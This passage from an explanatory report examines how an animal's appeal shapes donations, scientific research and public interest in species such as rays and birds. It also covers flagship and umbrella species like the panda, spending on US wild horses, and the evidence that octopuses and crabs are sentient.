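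Two other differences probably matter for threat in particular. People give up nothing when they donate imaginary money, so it is easier for them to act on principle. Most people also know that helping the species in greatest danger is the respectable answer. Borgi and colleagues raise the same concern, that people asked directly for their preferences may give the respectable answer, and this is one reason they tracked children's eyes.

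Information can still affect donations when people take it in. In *Seeing red but acting green*, videos that mentioned the human causes of a species' decline raised the average gift among donors from £7 to £9, but didn't persuade more people to give. Videos about lions persuaded more people to give, but didn't raise the average gift. Perhaps an attractive animal gets people to pay attention, and the facts then influence how much they give. If so, a survey that guarantees everyone's attention would underestimate how much a lion's appeal increases donations.

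### Which causal claims hold up

A causal claim is best supported when researchers change the feature themselves and measure the outcome of interest directly. By that standard, the evidence is strongest for babies and weakest for conservation budgets.

| Claim | Did researchers vary the feature? | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Infant-like proportions make a face look cuter | Yes, in human, dog and cat faces | Well, though the effect is small in pets |
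| They increase the wish to give care | Yes, in human infants only | Fairly well for women, doubtful for men |
| A more attractive picture brings a wild species more money | Yes, but with several edits at once and imaginary money | Moderately |
| Large size makes an animal more popular | Only in imaginary animals, with conflicting results | Mostly by correlation |
| Likeness to humans makes an animal more popular | Only eye position and fur, which had no detectable effect | By correlation |
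| Danger adds to an animal's appeal | No | By correlation |

Research still lacks an experiment that shows different donors different pictures of the same wild animal and counts the real money they give. Salazar, Neves and colleagues (2021), in *Picturing donations*, note that few real-world experiments have tested which images raise more for conservation. They ran one at a marine park in Portugal, where they put a donation box beside a poster and kept the poster's text the same throughout. A similar set-up could test a retouched picture of a frog against an unretouched one.

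## Which species scientists study and the public looks up

Two recent studies, one of North American birds and one of rays and skates, suggest that an animal's looks influence whether biologists study it, although in principle they choose what to study for scientific reasons. In both studies, how easily researchers could reach an animal mattered at least as much as its looks.

### Fancy and familiar birds

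Fischer, Otten and colleagues (2025), in *Six-decade research bias towards fancy and familiar bird species*, counted papers published from 1965 to 2020 on 293 species of perching birds and their close relatives in the United States and Canada. According to Cornell College's *New study finds research bias in the world of fancy birds* (2025), the team collected more than 27,000 papers, then dropped those from outside biology and those covering more than three species.

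They gave the male of each species a score for visual appeal. The notes to their published data show how they added it up.

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1.5 for each of blue, yellow and green; 1 for each of red, orange and purple; 0.5 for each of black, white, grey and brown |
| Pattern (how much the tone varies across the bird) | 3.2 on average, up to 7.5 |
| Lightness | 1.7 on average, up to 3.3 |
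| Body mass (on a logarithmic scale) | 1.6 on average, up to 3.4 |
| Iridescence | 0 or 1 |
| Crest | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Another striking feature, such as a very long tail | 0 or 1 |

A blue and white bird therefore gets 2 points for colour, and an all-grey one gets 0.5. The researchers chose the features from earlier work on what people like to look at but set the weights themselves. The score includes no ratings of these particular birds.

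A species' appeal, the size of its breeding range and the number of universities inside that range together explained nearly half of the variation in how many papers it had. An earlier version of the paper, *Drab and distant birds are studied less than their fancy-feathered friends*, gives the figure as 45 per cent. It also reports that the most attractive tenth of birds had 3.0 times as much research as the least attractive tenth. The same comparison between the top and bottom tenths gave a ratio of 3.8 for range size and 3.5 for number of universities.

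These ratios don't show how much of the 45 per cent each factor accounts for, because larger ranges usually contain more universities. But they suggest that the birds' looks mattered somewhat less than convenience. Within the appeal score, colour and pattern were the best predictors.

The tree swallow shows how hard it is to separate a bird's appeal from other reasons for studying it. It had the most papers of any bird in the study, 597, and according to Inside Climate News' *‘Beauty Bias’ for Wildlife Among the Public and Researchers Could Jeopardize Conservation*, it was also one of the two highest scorers for appeal. But it readily nests in boxes that people put up, and The Revelator, an environmental news site, suggests this may be why it gets so much attention. At the other extreme, the Philadelphia vireo, the black-chinned sparrow and the crissal thrasher had no papers in the analysis,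 according to Audubon's *‘Flashy, Sexy Warblers’ and Other Beautiful Birds Are Studied Much More*. Silas Fischer told The Revelator that the data show a trend but can't show that researchers chose or neglected any particular species because of its looks.

Birds named after people, such as Cooper's hawk, had about half as many papers written about them as other birds. There is no obvious reason why a name would put ornithologists off, so these birds may share some other disadvantage that the study didn't measure.

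### Rays and skates

Fischer and colleagues found that endangered birds scored higher for appeal than other birds, so it is hard to tell whether being endangered itself attracts research. *Too threatened to try* addressed that problem directly, covering 651 of the roughly 667 known species of rays and skates ("rays" from here on) and 7,124 papers published since 1885. The median species had only two papers.

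Many factors that attract research also affect a ray's chances of survival. Large rays, for example, get more attention, and their populations grow slowly, so fishing depletes them more easily. The researchers drew a diagram of which factors they believed caused which, and used it to decide what to adjust for when estimating each effect. For extinction risk, they adjusted for depth, range, body size, the wealth of the countries in the range, the year scientists described the species, and its evolutionary relationships. The diagram implied 35 patterns in the data, and all of them appeared. This is reassuring, but a different diagram could imply the same patterns.

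The table converts the main coefficients into ratios. The ratios apply to the number of papers plus one, because the model used the logarithm of that number. For measured quantities such as size, each row compares species two standard deviations apart.

| Comparison | Ratio of research |
|---|---|
| Reaches shallower water | 10.6 |
| Larger body | 3.9 |
| Earlier scientific description | 3.2 |
| Diamond-shaped body instead of wedge-shaped | 3.1 |
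| Larger range | 1.8 |
| Wealthier countries in its range | 1.5 |
| Stronger contrast between light and dark | 1.3 |
| Vulnerable instead of critically endangered | 1.5 |
| Near threatened instead of critically endangered | 1.5 |
| Vulnerable instead of endangered | 1.4 |

Depth had by far the largest effect. Of the 136 species that live only below 200 metres, 88 per cent had one paper or none.

Colour had no detectable effect, unlike in the birds, but most rays are black, grey, brown or beige. Size and shape were the clearest signs of charisma. The diamond-shaped group includes the manta and eagle rays. Size is an ambiguous sign, though, because larger species also tend to be worth more to fisheries.

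The effect of extinction risk was modest. A critically endangered ray with two papers could be expected to have three or four if it were only vulnerable. Vulnerable rays plausibly get between 1.1 and 2.0 times as many papers as comparable critically endangered ones. The evidence that critically endangered rays get less research than rays of least concern is weak.

The result also depends on adjusting for the rays' size, range and depth. Before adjustment, critically endangered rays had about as much research as those in every other category except data deficient, which had less. After adjustment, they had fewer papers than expected, which suggests that their risk of extinction doesn't attract researchers and may put them off.

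Another weakness is that the study compares papers going back to 1885 with Red List categories from 2025. A ray's current category can't have influenced a paper written decades before anyone assessed the species.

The researchers call the levels of threat that attract the most study a "Goldilocks" zone. The case that worries them most is the Java stingaree, a small, plain, disc-shaped ray with a restricted range in a low-income region. It is the first marine fish that people are known to have driven to extinction. Scientists described it in 1864, and it lived in shallow water, but they had hardly studied it before it disappeared. The Red List had classed it as critically endangered since 2006.

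That category can't explain the previous 142 years of neglect. The animal's looks, small range and location are more plausible explanations. More papers might not have saved it, but other species are in a similar position. The study lists 51 endangered or critically endangered rays with three papers or fewer.

### Mammals and insects

The imbalance is much larger across the animal kingdom. *Scientific research on animal biodiversity is systematically biased towards vertebrates* (Titley, Snaddon and Turner, 2017) uses a random sample of 526 research papers, 5 per cent of those published from 1995 to 2015 with "biodiversity" in the title. The last column below is the representation ratio, with the number of known species as the baseline.

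| Group | Share of known animal species | Share of papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.4% | 12% | 30 |
| Birds | 0.7% | 13% | 19 |
| Insects | At least 70% | 23% | 0.33 at most |

Insects appeared in more papers than mammals did, but mammals got about 90 times as much attention per species. Papers about mammals or birds usually had just "biodiversity" in the title, while papers about invertebrates usually named the group, as if it were a special case.

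*Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern* used software to classify 1.38 million papers from 606 journals, because searching titles for one word could miss a lot of insect research. Vertebrates appeared in 53.9 per cent of the papers that mentioned animals, about 11 times their 4.7 per cent share of species. Their share of papers has stayed about the same since 2001, when biologists were beginning to publish complaints about the bias.

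### Convenience, location and rarity

Lauryn Benedict, an ornithologist who commented on the bird study for Audubon, said that part of the pattern may come from biologists sensibly choosing the species that best suit their questions. For instance, a bird with a huge range lets them compare populations in different places, which is a good reason to study it even if other birds are in more danger.

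Where a species lives also affects whether scientists study it. Titley and colleagues found that countries with larger economies had more biodiversity research, and that much of central Africa had none in their sample. For a given number of threatened species, tropical countries had fewer papers than temperate ones. A tropical frog may therefore go unstudied because few biologists work nearby, regardless of its appeal. But distance from researchers doesn't explain the preference for vertebrates, which was stronger in the tropics, where 43 per cent of studies included invertebrates, compared with 63 per cent of temperate studies.

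Rare species are harder to study. A researcher who needs 50 animals for a statistical test can't use a species with 20 left, and permits to handle endangered animals may be hard to get. The ray study included neither population size nor permits, so it doesn't show whether researchers avoid the most threatened rays or can't find enough of them, though the lack of knowledge is equally bad for the rays either way.

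For *Drivers of Taxonomic Bias in Ecology and Evolution*, Pollo and Kasumovic (2026) surveyed 868 people who had studied animal behaviour. Within a group such as birds, the more popular species tended to be those that researchers considered easier to work with, but convenience explained very little of the difference in popularity between groups. Respondents rarely described birds and mammals as easier to find, keep or observe than other animals, yet 43 per cent had worked with birds and 43 per cent with mammals. They considered molluscs easy to work with, but only 6 per cent had done so.

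Fondness matched the pattern between groups much better, since respondents felt more warmly about vertebrates. This is the best evidence that affection influences which broad groups scientists study, but only about 5 per cent of the people who received the invitation completed the survey. Most respondents also said that their interest in a group had grown after they worked with it, so the work itself probably produced some of the fondness. Many hadn't chosen their species themselves, because a supervisor had suggested it.

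### What people search for

Public curiosity is similarly uneven. Davies, Cowley and colleagues (2018), in *Popular interest in vertebrates does not reflect extinction risk*, looked up 36,873 vertebrate species on Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. They used each animal's scientific name and its common names in English, French and Spanish for searches from 2004 to 2014. They included only searches about wildlife, which excluded searches for Jaguar cars, for example.

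Only 1,598 species, or 4.3 per cent, had enough searches for Google to report a figure. The share was almost the same among endangered and critically endangered species, at 173 out of 3,962, or 4.4 per cent. Overall, being close to extinction made almost no difference to whether people searched for a species that often, though the classes differed.

| Class | Species in the 100 most searched | Share of its species in the top 1,000 | Did searches rise with extinction risk? |
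|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 57 | 6.6% | Yes |
| Fish | 22 | 3.2% | Mixed |
| Birds | 17 | 2.0% | Yes, for critically endangered species that had enough searches |
| Reptiles | 4 | 1.6% | Only for vulnerable species |
| Amphibians | 0 | 0.4% | No |

Amphibians made up about a third of the 3,789 highly threatened species with too few searches to measure. People seem to notice mainly the threats to animals they already like, or else campaigns mainly publicize those threats.

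Affection is only one reason people look up a species. The 100 most searched species included common animals such as the mallard and the red fox, fish that people catch for sport, and the ivory-billed woodpecker, which is famous because it is probably extinct.

Davies and colleagues then compared searches with international aid for the 173 highly threatened species. Species with more searches were more likely to receive aid, and among the 70 or so that received any, those with more searches tended to receive more money. The researchers accept that, as with the LIFE projects, the money may have caused some of the popularity. Popularity also does not appear to have been enough to rescue a species, since populations were declining in 73 per cent of the much-searched species and 71 per cent of the others.

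### The feedback loop

Several of these studies describe a feedback loop. An attractive species draws researchers, whose papers give Red List assessors the information they need. An assessment lets funders see that the species is in danger, and some of the money they give pays for more research, which makes the species better known and easier to study. A drab species that nobody studies gets none of this. Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues (2023), in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, call the last stage of this neglect "societal extinction", in which people stop paying attention to a species and forget it, sometimes while it is still alive.

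The evidence for each link varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal brings study | Attractive birds and large rays have more papers | Measured, mostly as a correlation |
| Study brings an assessment | Assessed turtles have more papers than other turtles | Measured as a correlation, direction unclear |
| An assessment makes funding possible | Some funders favour certain Red List categories | Documented as policy, effect on funding assumed |
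| Funding brings more study | Some agencies reserve research money for priority species | Mostly assumed |

*Which turtle should I study?* found an average of 86 papers per species for turtles with a Red List assessment and 15 for those that were unassessed or data deficient. Research may have made the assessments possible, assessments may have attracted research, or both may be easier for well-known turtles. Among assessed turtles, threatened species were not clearly studied more or less than others.

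A shortage of published research makes it harder to assess how threatened a species is, but not impossible. Assessors had put all 51 of the little-studied rays mentioned above in one of the two highest threat categories. An assessment doesn't guarantee funding, since most threatened species received no international grants.

The link between web searches and aid suggests that popular species can also attract funding without anyone studying them first.

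Education could also contribute to this bias. *Evaluating conservation biology texts for bias in biodiversity representation* (Stahl, Lepczyk and Christoffel, 2020) found that mammals made up 31 per cent of the examples of particular species or groups in seven conservation textbooks, while amphibians made up the smallest share of any main group. Students who learn from these books and then take a supervisor's advice about what to study could continue the pattern without any strong preference of their own. Nobody has tested whether the textbooks influence what students choose to study.

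The ray researchers couldn't estimate the feedback loop because their method doesn't allow circular effects. They also had few cases to study, since the conservation status of only four of about 1,200 shark and ray species has improved.

If the loop were strong, popular groups should take a growing share of research, but vertebrates' share of ecology and evolution papers has hardly changed in 25 years. The largest shift for any single group was a rise of 3.7 percentage points for fish. According to the earlier version of the bird study, the gap is widening. Even with steady shares, the gap in the number of papers grows when total output does, because vertebrates keep getting about half of a larger total. On this evidence, the loop preserves an old imbalance more than it worsens it.

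## Whether popular species pay for the protection of others

The best defence of spending on popular species is that frogs and beetles benefit from it too. Someone who adopts a tiger might ignore an appeal for a frog, so tiger appeals raise money that conservation would not otherwise have. A tiger reserve also shelters the other species that live there. The tiger is a flagship species if the fundraising claim is right and an umbrella species if the ecological claim is right, and either claim could be true without the other.

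### Do flagships raise more money?

Thomas-Walters and Raihani, in *Supporting Conservation*, tested the fundraising claim with real money. They recruited 1,306 Americans through an online labour market, gave them 50 cents each, and asked how much they wanted to donate to the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF). Some people first read about the effect of climate change on a flagship species (the Asian elephant, polar bear or tiger). Others read about its effect on a species that charities had apparently never used in a campaign (the dusky gopher frog, North Atlantic cod or western glacier stonefly). A control group read about the planet as a whole and saw no animal.

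People gave an average of 16 cents after reading about a flagship species, and 13 cents after reading either about the frog, cod or stonefly or an appeal without an animal. The flagships raised nearly a quarter more, but the margin of error runs from no effect to about four cents. People's attitudes to climate change and to other species predicted their gifts much better than the species they read about did. It made no difference whether the photograph showed one animal or several.

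WWF's adoption scheme in the United States involves larger sums. In *Increased conservation marketing effort has major fundraising benefits*, Veríssimo, Vaughan and colleagues analysed adoptions of 97 species from 2007 to 2011. The polar bear, tiger and grey wolf were the most popular. More appealing species had more adoptions, and so did more threatened ones, unlike at the Paris zoo. Mammals had fewer adoptions than other animals of similar appeal and threat status, but those other animals included sea turtles, whale sharks and hummingbirds, so this is little evidence that donors are fond of fish in general.

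These adoptions are symbolic, and WWF can spend the money on its wider work, including habitats and climate change. The flagship defence depends on this kind of spending. Thomas-Walters and Raihani report that individuals gave WWF's American branch more than $98 million in 2015, about a third of its operating revenue. Neither study shows how much of WWF's income reached species that few people would adopt.

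### EDGE and the unpopular mammals

The Zoological Society of London's EDGE of Existence programme tries to raise money for animals that most campaigns ignore. EDGE stands for "Evolutionarily Distinct, Globally Endangered", and the programme ranks species by a formula that combines both. Its top 100 mammals therefore include many bats and rodents. Unlike WWF, it raises money for each species separately.

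Veríssimo and colleagues counted how often visitors to the EDGE website in 2008 clicked the "Support EDGE" button on each mammal's page. The three species with the most clicks were the long-eared jerboa, the red slender loris and the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin that was probably already extinct. The twelve species with no clicks were all rodents, insectivores or bats. Appealing species got more clicks, as did species near the top of the list and the ten "focal" species that staff had picked for extra publicity.

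The researchers then used their model to predict what promotion would do for the ten least appealing mammals. Making them focal species would multiply their clicks by 15, and also moving them to the first page would raise this to nearly 26. The second figure sounds enormous, but these animals started from almost nothing. The model predicts the square root of the number of clicks, and focal status adds about 2.6 to it. If that multiplies the clicks by 15, then:

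√clicks + 2.6 = √15 × √clicks

√clicks ≈ 0.9, so clicks ≈ 0.8

A typical unappealing mammal would therefore go from about one click to about 21. The study also predicts that it would then get 60 per cent more clicks than an unpromoted appealing mammal, and that full promotion would quadruple the appealing mammal's clicks.

| Average mammal in the group | Clicks without promotion | Clicks as a focal species on the first page | Gain |
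|---|---|---|---|
| Ten least appealing | 0.8 | 21 | 20 |
| Ten most appealing | 13 | 52 | 39 |

The Conversation's *Even ugly animals can win hearts and dollars*, an account of the research by members of the team, puts the gap without promotion at tenfold, somewhat smaller than in the table. With either figure, promotion makes a bigger proportional difference for unappealing animals but attracts more extra clicks for appealing ones.

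Which animals a charity should promote therefore depends on how it divides the money. A charity that pools its income can advertise polar bears and spend the proceeds on frogs, but one that reserves each gift for the advertised species has to advertise frogs to raise money for them.

The predictions are also about clicks, and nobody knows how many of the people who clicked gave money. EDGE staff may have picked focal species they expected to do well. If so, the same publicity would do less for an obscure shrew.

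### New money or diverted money?

Neither study tested whether giving to one species reduces donations to another. In Thomas-Walters and Raihani's experiment, each person saw a single appeal, so the extra three cents came out of what they would otherwise have kept. This seems to be new money, although the participants had no other charity to choose from and nobody checked whether they gave less elsewhere afterwards.

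Veríssimo and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite research on online giving that suggests donors divide a "somewhat fixed pool" of money, and accept that a very large increase in donations for unappealing species would require new donors. Some displacement is unavoidable on the EDGE website because the first page has room for only ten species.

Even if all the extra money is new, other species don't automatically gain. Suppose, as in the experiment, that a tiger appeal raises 16 cents from each person and a frog appeal would have raised 13. If the charity runs the tiger appeal and spends more than 3 of the 16 cents (about 19 per cent) on tigers, frogs get less than they would have from their own appeal. That limit would be higher if the charity would never have run the frog appeal, or if tigers had a bigger advantage than in the experiment.

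Promoting one species can also draw sympathy away from another. Thomas-Walters and Raihani describe a 1980s campaign that made the imperial parrot a flagship species and unintentionally turned people against the red-necked parrot, which was similarly threatened. Putting a popular and an unpopular species in the same appeal can backfire too, as it did with the otters and water voles.

Conservation scientists in New Zealand modelled the process from sponsorship to spending. According to Nautilus' *Conservationists are learning how to use a pretty face*, they found that concentrating on flagship species helped threatened species in the same habitats somewhat but did more harm than good to biodiversity overall. A plan that considered both charisma and genetic distinctiveness did better. New Zealand's conservation agencies have begun to adopt some of the recommendations, but the team had not tested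 the model elsewhere.

### Making other animals popular

Some campaigners try to change which animals people like. The Ugly Animal Preservation Society, a comedy project founded by the British biologist Simon Watt, held a public vote in 2013 that made the blobfish its mascot. The vote made the blobfish famous, but it's unclear whether it helped blobfish in the wild.

The evidence for awareness days is better, although the effect is small. The Revelator describes a study of 16 such days, for animals including pangolins, wombats and polar bears. Google searches for the species rose by an average of 3.07 per cent on the day. Searching is free, so this is weak evidence about donations.

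Davies and colleagues doubt that marketing can remove the bias. They think it can help appealing species that people have overlooked, but is just as vulnerable to cultural preferences as other kinds of conservation. The EDGE data partly support them. With the same promotion, the most appealing mammals always did better than the least appealing ones, so marketing could close the gap only if charities promoted unappealing species more.

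Campaigns could also use symbols other than species. The Environmental Change Institute's *Beyond pandas* describes a proposal to draw on a wider range of symbols, chosen to suit the audience's preferences and cultural values.

### What lives under the panda's umbrella

The giant panda is a good test of the ecological claim because it has attracted so much money. Zoos pay the Chinese government up to $1 million a year for a pair, according to Mongabay's *Protecting pandas shields other species in China* (2015). China now has 67 panda reserves, and in 2016 the Red List moved the panda from endangered to vulnerable.

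Li and Pimm (2016), in *China's endemic vertebrates sheltering under the protective umbrella of the giant panda*, compared the panda's habitat with the ranges of forest birds, mammals and amphibians that live only in China. They counted only the remaining forest at a suitable altitude within each range, then identified the 5 per cent of land with the most of these species, which they called centres of endemism. More than 96 per cent of panda habitat overlapped with these centres. Money spent on almost any panda forest therefore goes to a place with many other species worth protecting.

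Mongabay reports that the panda's range overlapped with the ranges of 70 per cent of the forest birds, 70 per cent of the forest mammals and 31 per cent of the amphibians found only in mainland China. The 96 per cent figure is therefore not the share of those species that live alongside pandas. Amphibians often live in very small areas, which a panda reserve can easily miss. Li and Pimm counted 14 mammals, 20 birds and 82 amphibians without adequate protection, many of them in mountains that have no pandas. So amphibians, the vertebrates that receive the least from international grants, also benefit least from panda conservation. The study left out plants and invertebrates because nobody has mapped their ranges in enough detail.

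A map can show that a species lives in a reserve, but not that it is doing well there. One study checked four predators in the giant panda's range by comparing surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s with images from nearly 8,000 camera traps between 2008 and 2018. Peking University's *Retreat of large carnivores in the giant panda distribution range* (2020) summarises the study, and Faunalytics' *Success For One Does Not Equal Success For All* gives the number of protected areas as 73.

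| Predator | Loss from protected areas in the panda's range |
|---|---|
| Dhole (Asian wild dog) | 95% |
| Leopard | 81% |
| Wolf | 77% |
| Snow leopard | 38% |

Space is a better explanation for these losses than lack of charisma, since the leopard and the wolf are both among Albert and colleagues' 20 most charismatic animals. MacNamara (2020) reports in *Leopards, wolves vanishing from panda conservation areas* that a panda uses up to 13 square kilometres, while each predator can roam over more than 100. A typical reserve of 350 square kilometres would have room for about 27 panda ranges side by side but only three of the predators' ranges. The predators also suffered from poaching, logging and disease.

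The study can't show that panda reserves harmed predators, or even that they failed to help, without a comparison with similar forests outside the reserves, where losses may have been greater. Some of the decline may also have happened before the land was protected, because China expanded its reserves considerably in the decade or so before 2015. Sheng Li, who led the study, told MacNamara that panda conservation had helped small carnivores, pheasants and songbirds, and he still considers the panda an effective umbrella for many species.

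Jianguo Liu, a researcher at Michigan State University, told Mongabay in 2015 that the overlap study showed that money spent on pandas benefited many other species. He was more cautious after working on a later camera-trap study, and is quoted in the university's *Pandas' popularity 'umbrella' not protecting neighbors* warning that what is good for a panda is not automatically good for other species.

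The panda habitat that other species share may also be shrinking. *Relationship Between Population Size and Habitat Area of Giant Pandas in China* examined 16 reserves with at least 25 pandas each and found that panda habitat had declined in 14 of them. Possible causes include livestock grazing, earthquakes and changes to reserve boundaries.

The best umbrella species may not be a famous animal. In a camera-trap survey in Sumatra, the sambar deer was the best indicator of how widely other animals occurred and of the range of ecological roles they filled, while the sun bear was the best indicator of the number of species. Faunalytics' *Rethinking Umbrella Species As A Conservation Strategy In The Tropics* reports that the researchers recommend an "umbrella fleet" of several species. Their cameras often missed small and tree-dwelling mammals, so a fleet chosen from their data might still protect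 those animals poorly.

### Choosing flagships and places together

Earlier studies found that protecting places just because they contain charismatic species is a poor way to cover other wildlife. In *Conservation prioritization can resolve the flagship species conundrum*, McGowan, Beaumont and colleagues (2020) asked how many fewer species a charity would cover if it looked for the places with the most species but also required each place to contain a flagship species.

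The researchers divided the world's land into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and kept the 10,200 that fell in globally distinctive ecological regions. They then selected sets of squares that together contained as many as possible of 19,616 non-flagship species, which they called background species. In one version, every chosen square also had to contain at least one of 534 possible flagships. They repeated this for eight scenarios, some of which allowed only threatened flagships, protected areas or places with little human impact.

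Squares chosen with the requirement that they contain a flagship species covered 79 to 89 per cent as many background species as the best choice of the same number of squares without it. Random choices averaged 39 to 55 per cent. In the best scenario, 47 squares with threatened flagships contained 6,849 background species, compared with 7,702 without the requirement and about 3,000 for a random choice. A charity that could afford only the ten best squares would still cover 87 to 97 per cent with the requirement, depending on the scenario.

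Requiring a flagship therefore sacrifices little, but this depends largely on having a long list of flagships. A charity limited to tigers, elephants and pandas would have far fewer places to choose from. The list of 534 species includes the birds and reptiles with the most Wikipedia traffic, as well as 183 "Cinderella" mammals, which are large and have forward-facing eyes but have not been used in campaigns. McGowan and colleagues assumed that, with enough marketing, all 534 could work equally well as flagships. The EDGE results suggest otherwise, since appealing species still did better when others received the same promotion.

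The study also counted a species as covered if any part of its range fell inside a chosen square. Each square covers 10,000 square kilometres, nearly 30 times the size of a typical panda reserve. A charity could therefore work in a chosen square and still miss the only valley where a frog species lives. The background species included amphibians, freshwater crustaceans and some insects, but no plants.

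McGowan and colleagues point out that a campaign for a whole region could show donors a monkey and spend the money on the region's rivers, provided the charity is honest about this. A popular species could then help fund the protection of others even where protecting its own habitat wouldn't protect them.

### Popular and still declining

Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues (2018) argue in *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* that popular animals don't have protection to spare, contrary to what the defence assumes. They looked at the top ten animals from the favourites survey, which cover 13 species because there are three kinds of elephant and two of gorilla. All except the wolf were threatened. Lions in Africa had declined by 54 per cent in three decades, and Grauer's gorillas by 77 per cent in less than 20 years.

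Many people don't know which animals are threatened. Researchers asked 96 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether various animals were threatened, and on average about half of the answers were wrong, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The students did better on pandas, tigers and polar bears.

Courchamp and colleagues suggest that people judge how common an animal is by how often they see pictures of it. They call these images "virtual populations" and argue that the images compete with real animals for attention. For a week, 42 volunteers in France recorded every animal on the list that they saw in an image or in captivity, and they saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. In 2010, shops in France sold 800,000 Sophie giraffe toys, more than eight times the number of giraffes left in Africa.

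Courchamp and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and accept that it would be hard to prove. Pandas, tigers and polar bears are hard to reconcile with it, because people constantly see pictures of them and still know that they are in danger. The researchers credit conservation campaigns for this awareness. The images may therefore mislead people only when nobody mentions the threat. An experiment could test this by showing some people many pictures of lions, with or without information about their decline, and then asking everyone for a donation.

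Affection may still help these animals, even though they are declining. Large animals need a lot of land, so they would probably be in trouble even if nobody liked them, and they might be worse off. But affection protects an animal only if it changes what happens where the animal lives. Direct killing is one of the main threats to these ten, and a child's love of a toy lion in Paris doesn't stop a poacher in Africa. Public affection for the panda came with a ban on the trade in its skins, action against poachers and dozens of reserves.

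Popular species can also be overfunded relative to frogs and still get too little money to recover. The 47 species that dominated international grants for single species averaged about $340,000 a year each. That is a large sum in amphibian conservation, but it would pay for little of the work needed to protect an animal that ranges across several countries.

Courchamp and colleagues propose that companies pay a fee to use threatened animals in their branding, much as they would to use a celebrity's photograph. Ensia reports that the United Nations Development Programme, an Australian production company and other firms launched a similar scheme in 2018, the Lion's Share Fund, which asks companies that advertise with animals to give a small percentage of their advertising budgets to conservation. The fund is voluntary, but Courchamp and colleagues think such a scheme must be compulsory to raise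 money on a large scale.

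## Sentience and protection: wild horses, octopuses and crabs

Spending that ignores extinction risk would be easier to defend if it went to the animals most able to suffer. Two cases help test whether people's concern for animals follows their capacity to suffer. The United States has a law specifically for wild horses, although they are not a threatened species. The United Kingdom gave octopuses, crabs and lobsters legal recognition because of evidence that they can suffer.

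### Wild horses and burros

The free-roaming horses of the American West descend from domestic animals. In 1971 Congress passed the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act to protect them and burros (donkeys) on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) manages most of the herds. Its *Program Data* estimates that 61,523 horses and 23,943 burros lived on BLM land in March 2026. The total of 85,466 is more than three times the agency's upper limit of 25,592. BLM also keeps 58,025 captured animals in corrals and pastures.

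The programme received $144.0 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bureau of Land Management* (2026). This is nearly twice the yearly average of all the international conservation grants that Guenard and colleagues counted. The President requested $106.8 million for 2027, but a House committee approved $144.0 million again. A stopgap law continues funding at the 2026 level until 11 December unless Congress passes a full budget sooner.

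BLM spends most of the money on holding captured animals, which took $101 million of its $153 million in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2025) puts the average lifetime cost of keeping one at about $27,500. That is more than the average threatened amphibian species received in international grants over 25 years. The money comes from different budgets, so spending less on horses wouldn't automatically help amphibians.

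The 1971 law doesn't require BLM to keep these animals for life. When officials decide they must remove excess horses, it requires them to offer healthy ones for adoption and destroy those that nobody wants. But the agencies have not killed healthy animals since 1982, and Congress has usually barred BLM from spending money on killing them. This protection may not last. Humane World for Animals' *President Trump’s proposed budget abandons wild horses to slaughter* warns that the 2027 budget request drops a ban on slaughter.

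The main objection to large herds is ecological. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Seeks Initial Input on Analysis of Wild Horse and Burro Management* argues that horses have few natural predators, so herds grow quickly and put pressure on limited forage and water. But BLM sets its limit on herd size partly to leave room for other uses of the land, including livestock grazing, so exceeding it doesn't prove ecological damage. *Wild horse population estimate shows futility of BLM practice* (2026), by the advocacy group Return to Freedom, points out that privately owned livestock far outnumber the horses.

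Return to Freedom also objects that removals break up family bands and put horses in overcrowded facilities without shade or shelter. Some horses die in the roundups, which often use helicopters to chase them into corrals. Nine died in a Colorado roundup in the summer of 2026, according to Boise State Public Radio's *BLM announces major investment in fertility control for wild horses* (2026). But horses could also suffer if the herds are left alone and grow until food and water run short.

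Removals haven't reduced the herds for long. BLM has taken more than 63,000 animals off the range since 2021, yet Return to Freedom calculates that the population is within 723 of its 2021 level. Fertility control could limit the herds without removing horses, and in September 2026 BLM announced $30 million for it. The agency says slowing a herd's growth requires treating about 75 per cent of mares every year. If half of the horses are mares, that would mean about 23,000 treatments a year, which would cost about $58 million at BLM's estimate of $2,500 each for the most common vaccine. BLM carried out only 921 treatments in 2025, and it says treating so many mares isn't feasible across most of the range. A newer vaccine that can last four years or more after a booster would reduce the cost.

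Symbolism explains why wild horses have a special law better than their capacity to suffer does. When BLM announced the fertility money, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum praised Americans' passion for "safeguarding the Spirit of the West". Capacity to suffer is a good reason to treat horses well, but there is no obvious reason to think that the cattle grazing on some of the same land feel less pain, and their owners send them to slaughter.

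### Eight criteria for sentience

Octopuses and crabs are a better test of whether protection can follow sentience, because the British government asked for a scientific review before it extended the law to them. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, assessed more than 300 studies. Cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The review, from the London School of Economics, used eight criteria:

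1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its response to injury.
5. It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns by association, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
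8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

No single criterion proves sentience. An animal could have nociceptors and withdraw from damage without feeling anything, so the first criterion is especially weak evidence on its own. Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group met each criterion, then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high. They called the evidence "substantial" if a group met at least three criteria, "strong" for at least five and "very strong" for at least seven.

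| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Anomuran crabs (such as hermit crabs) | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the threshold |
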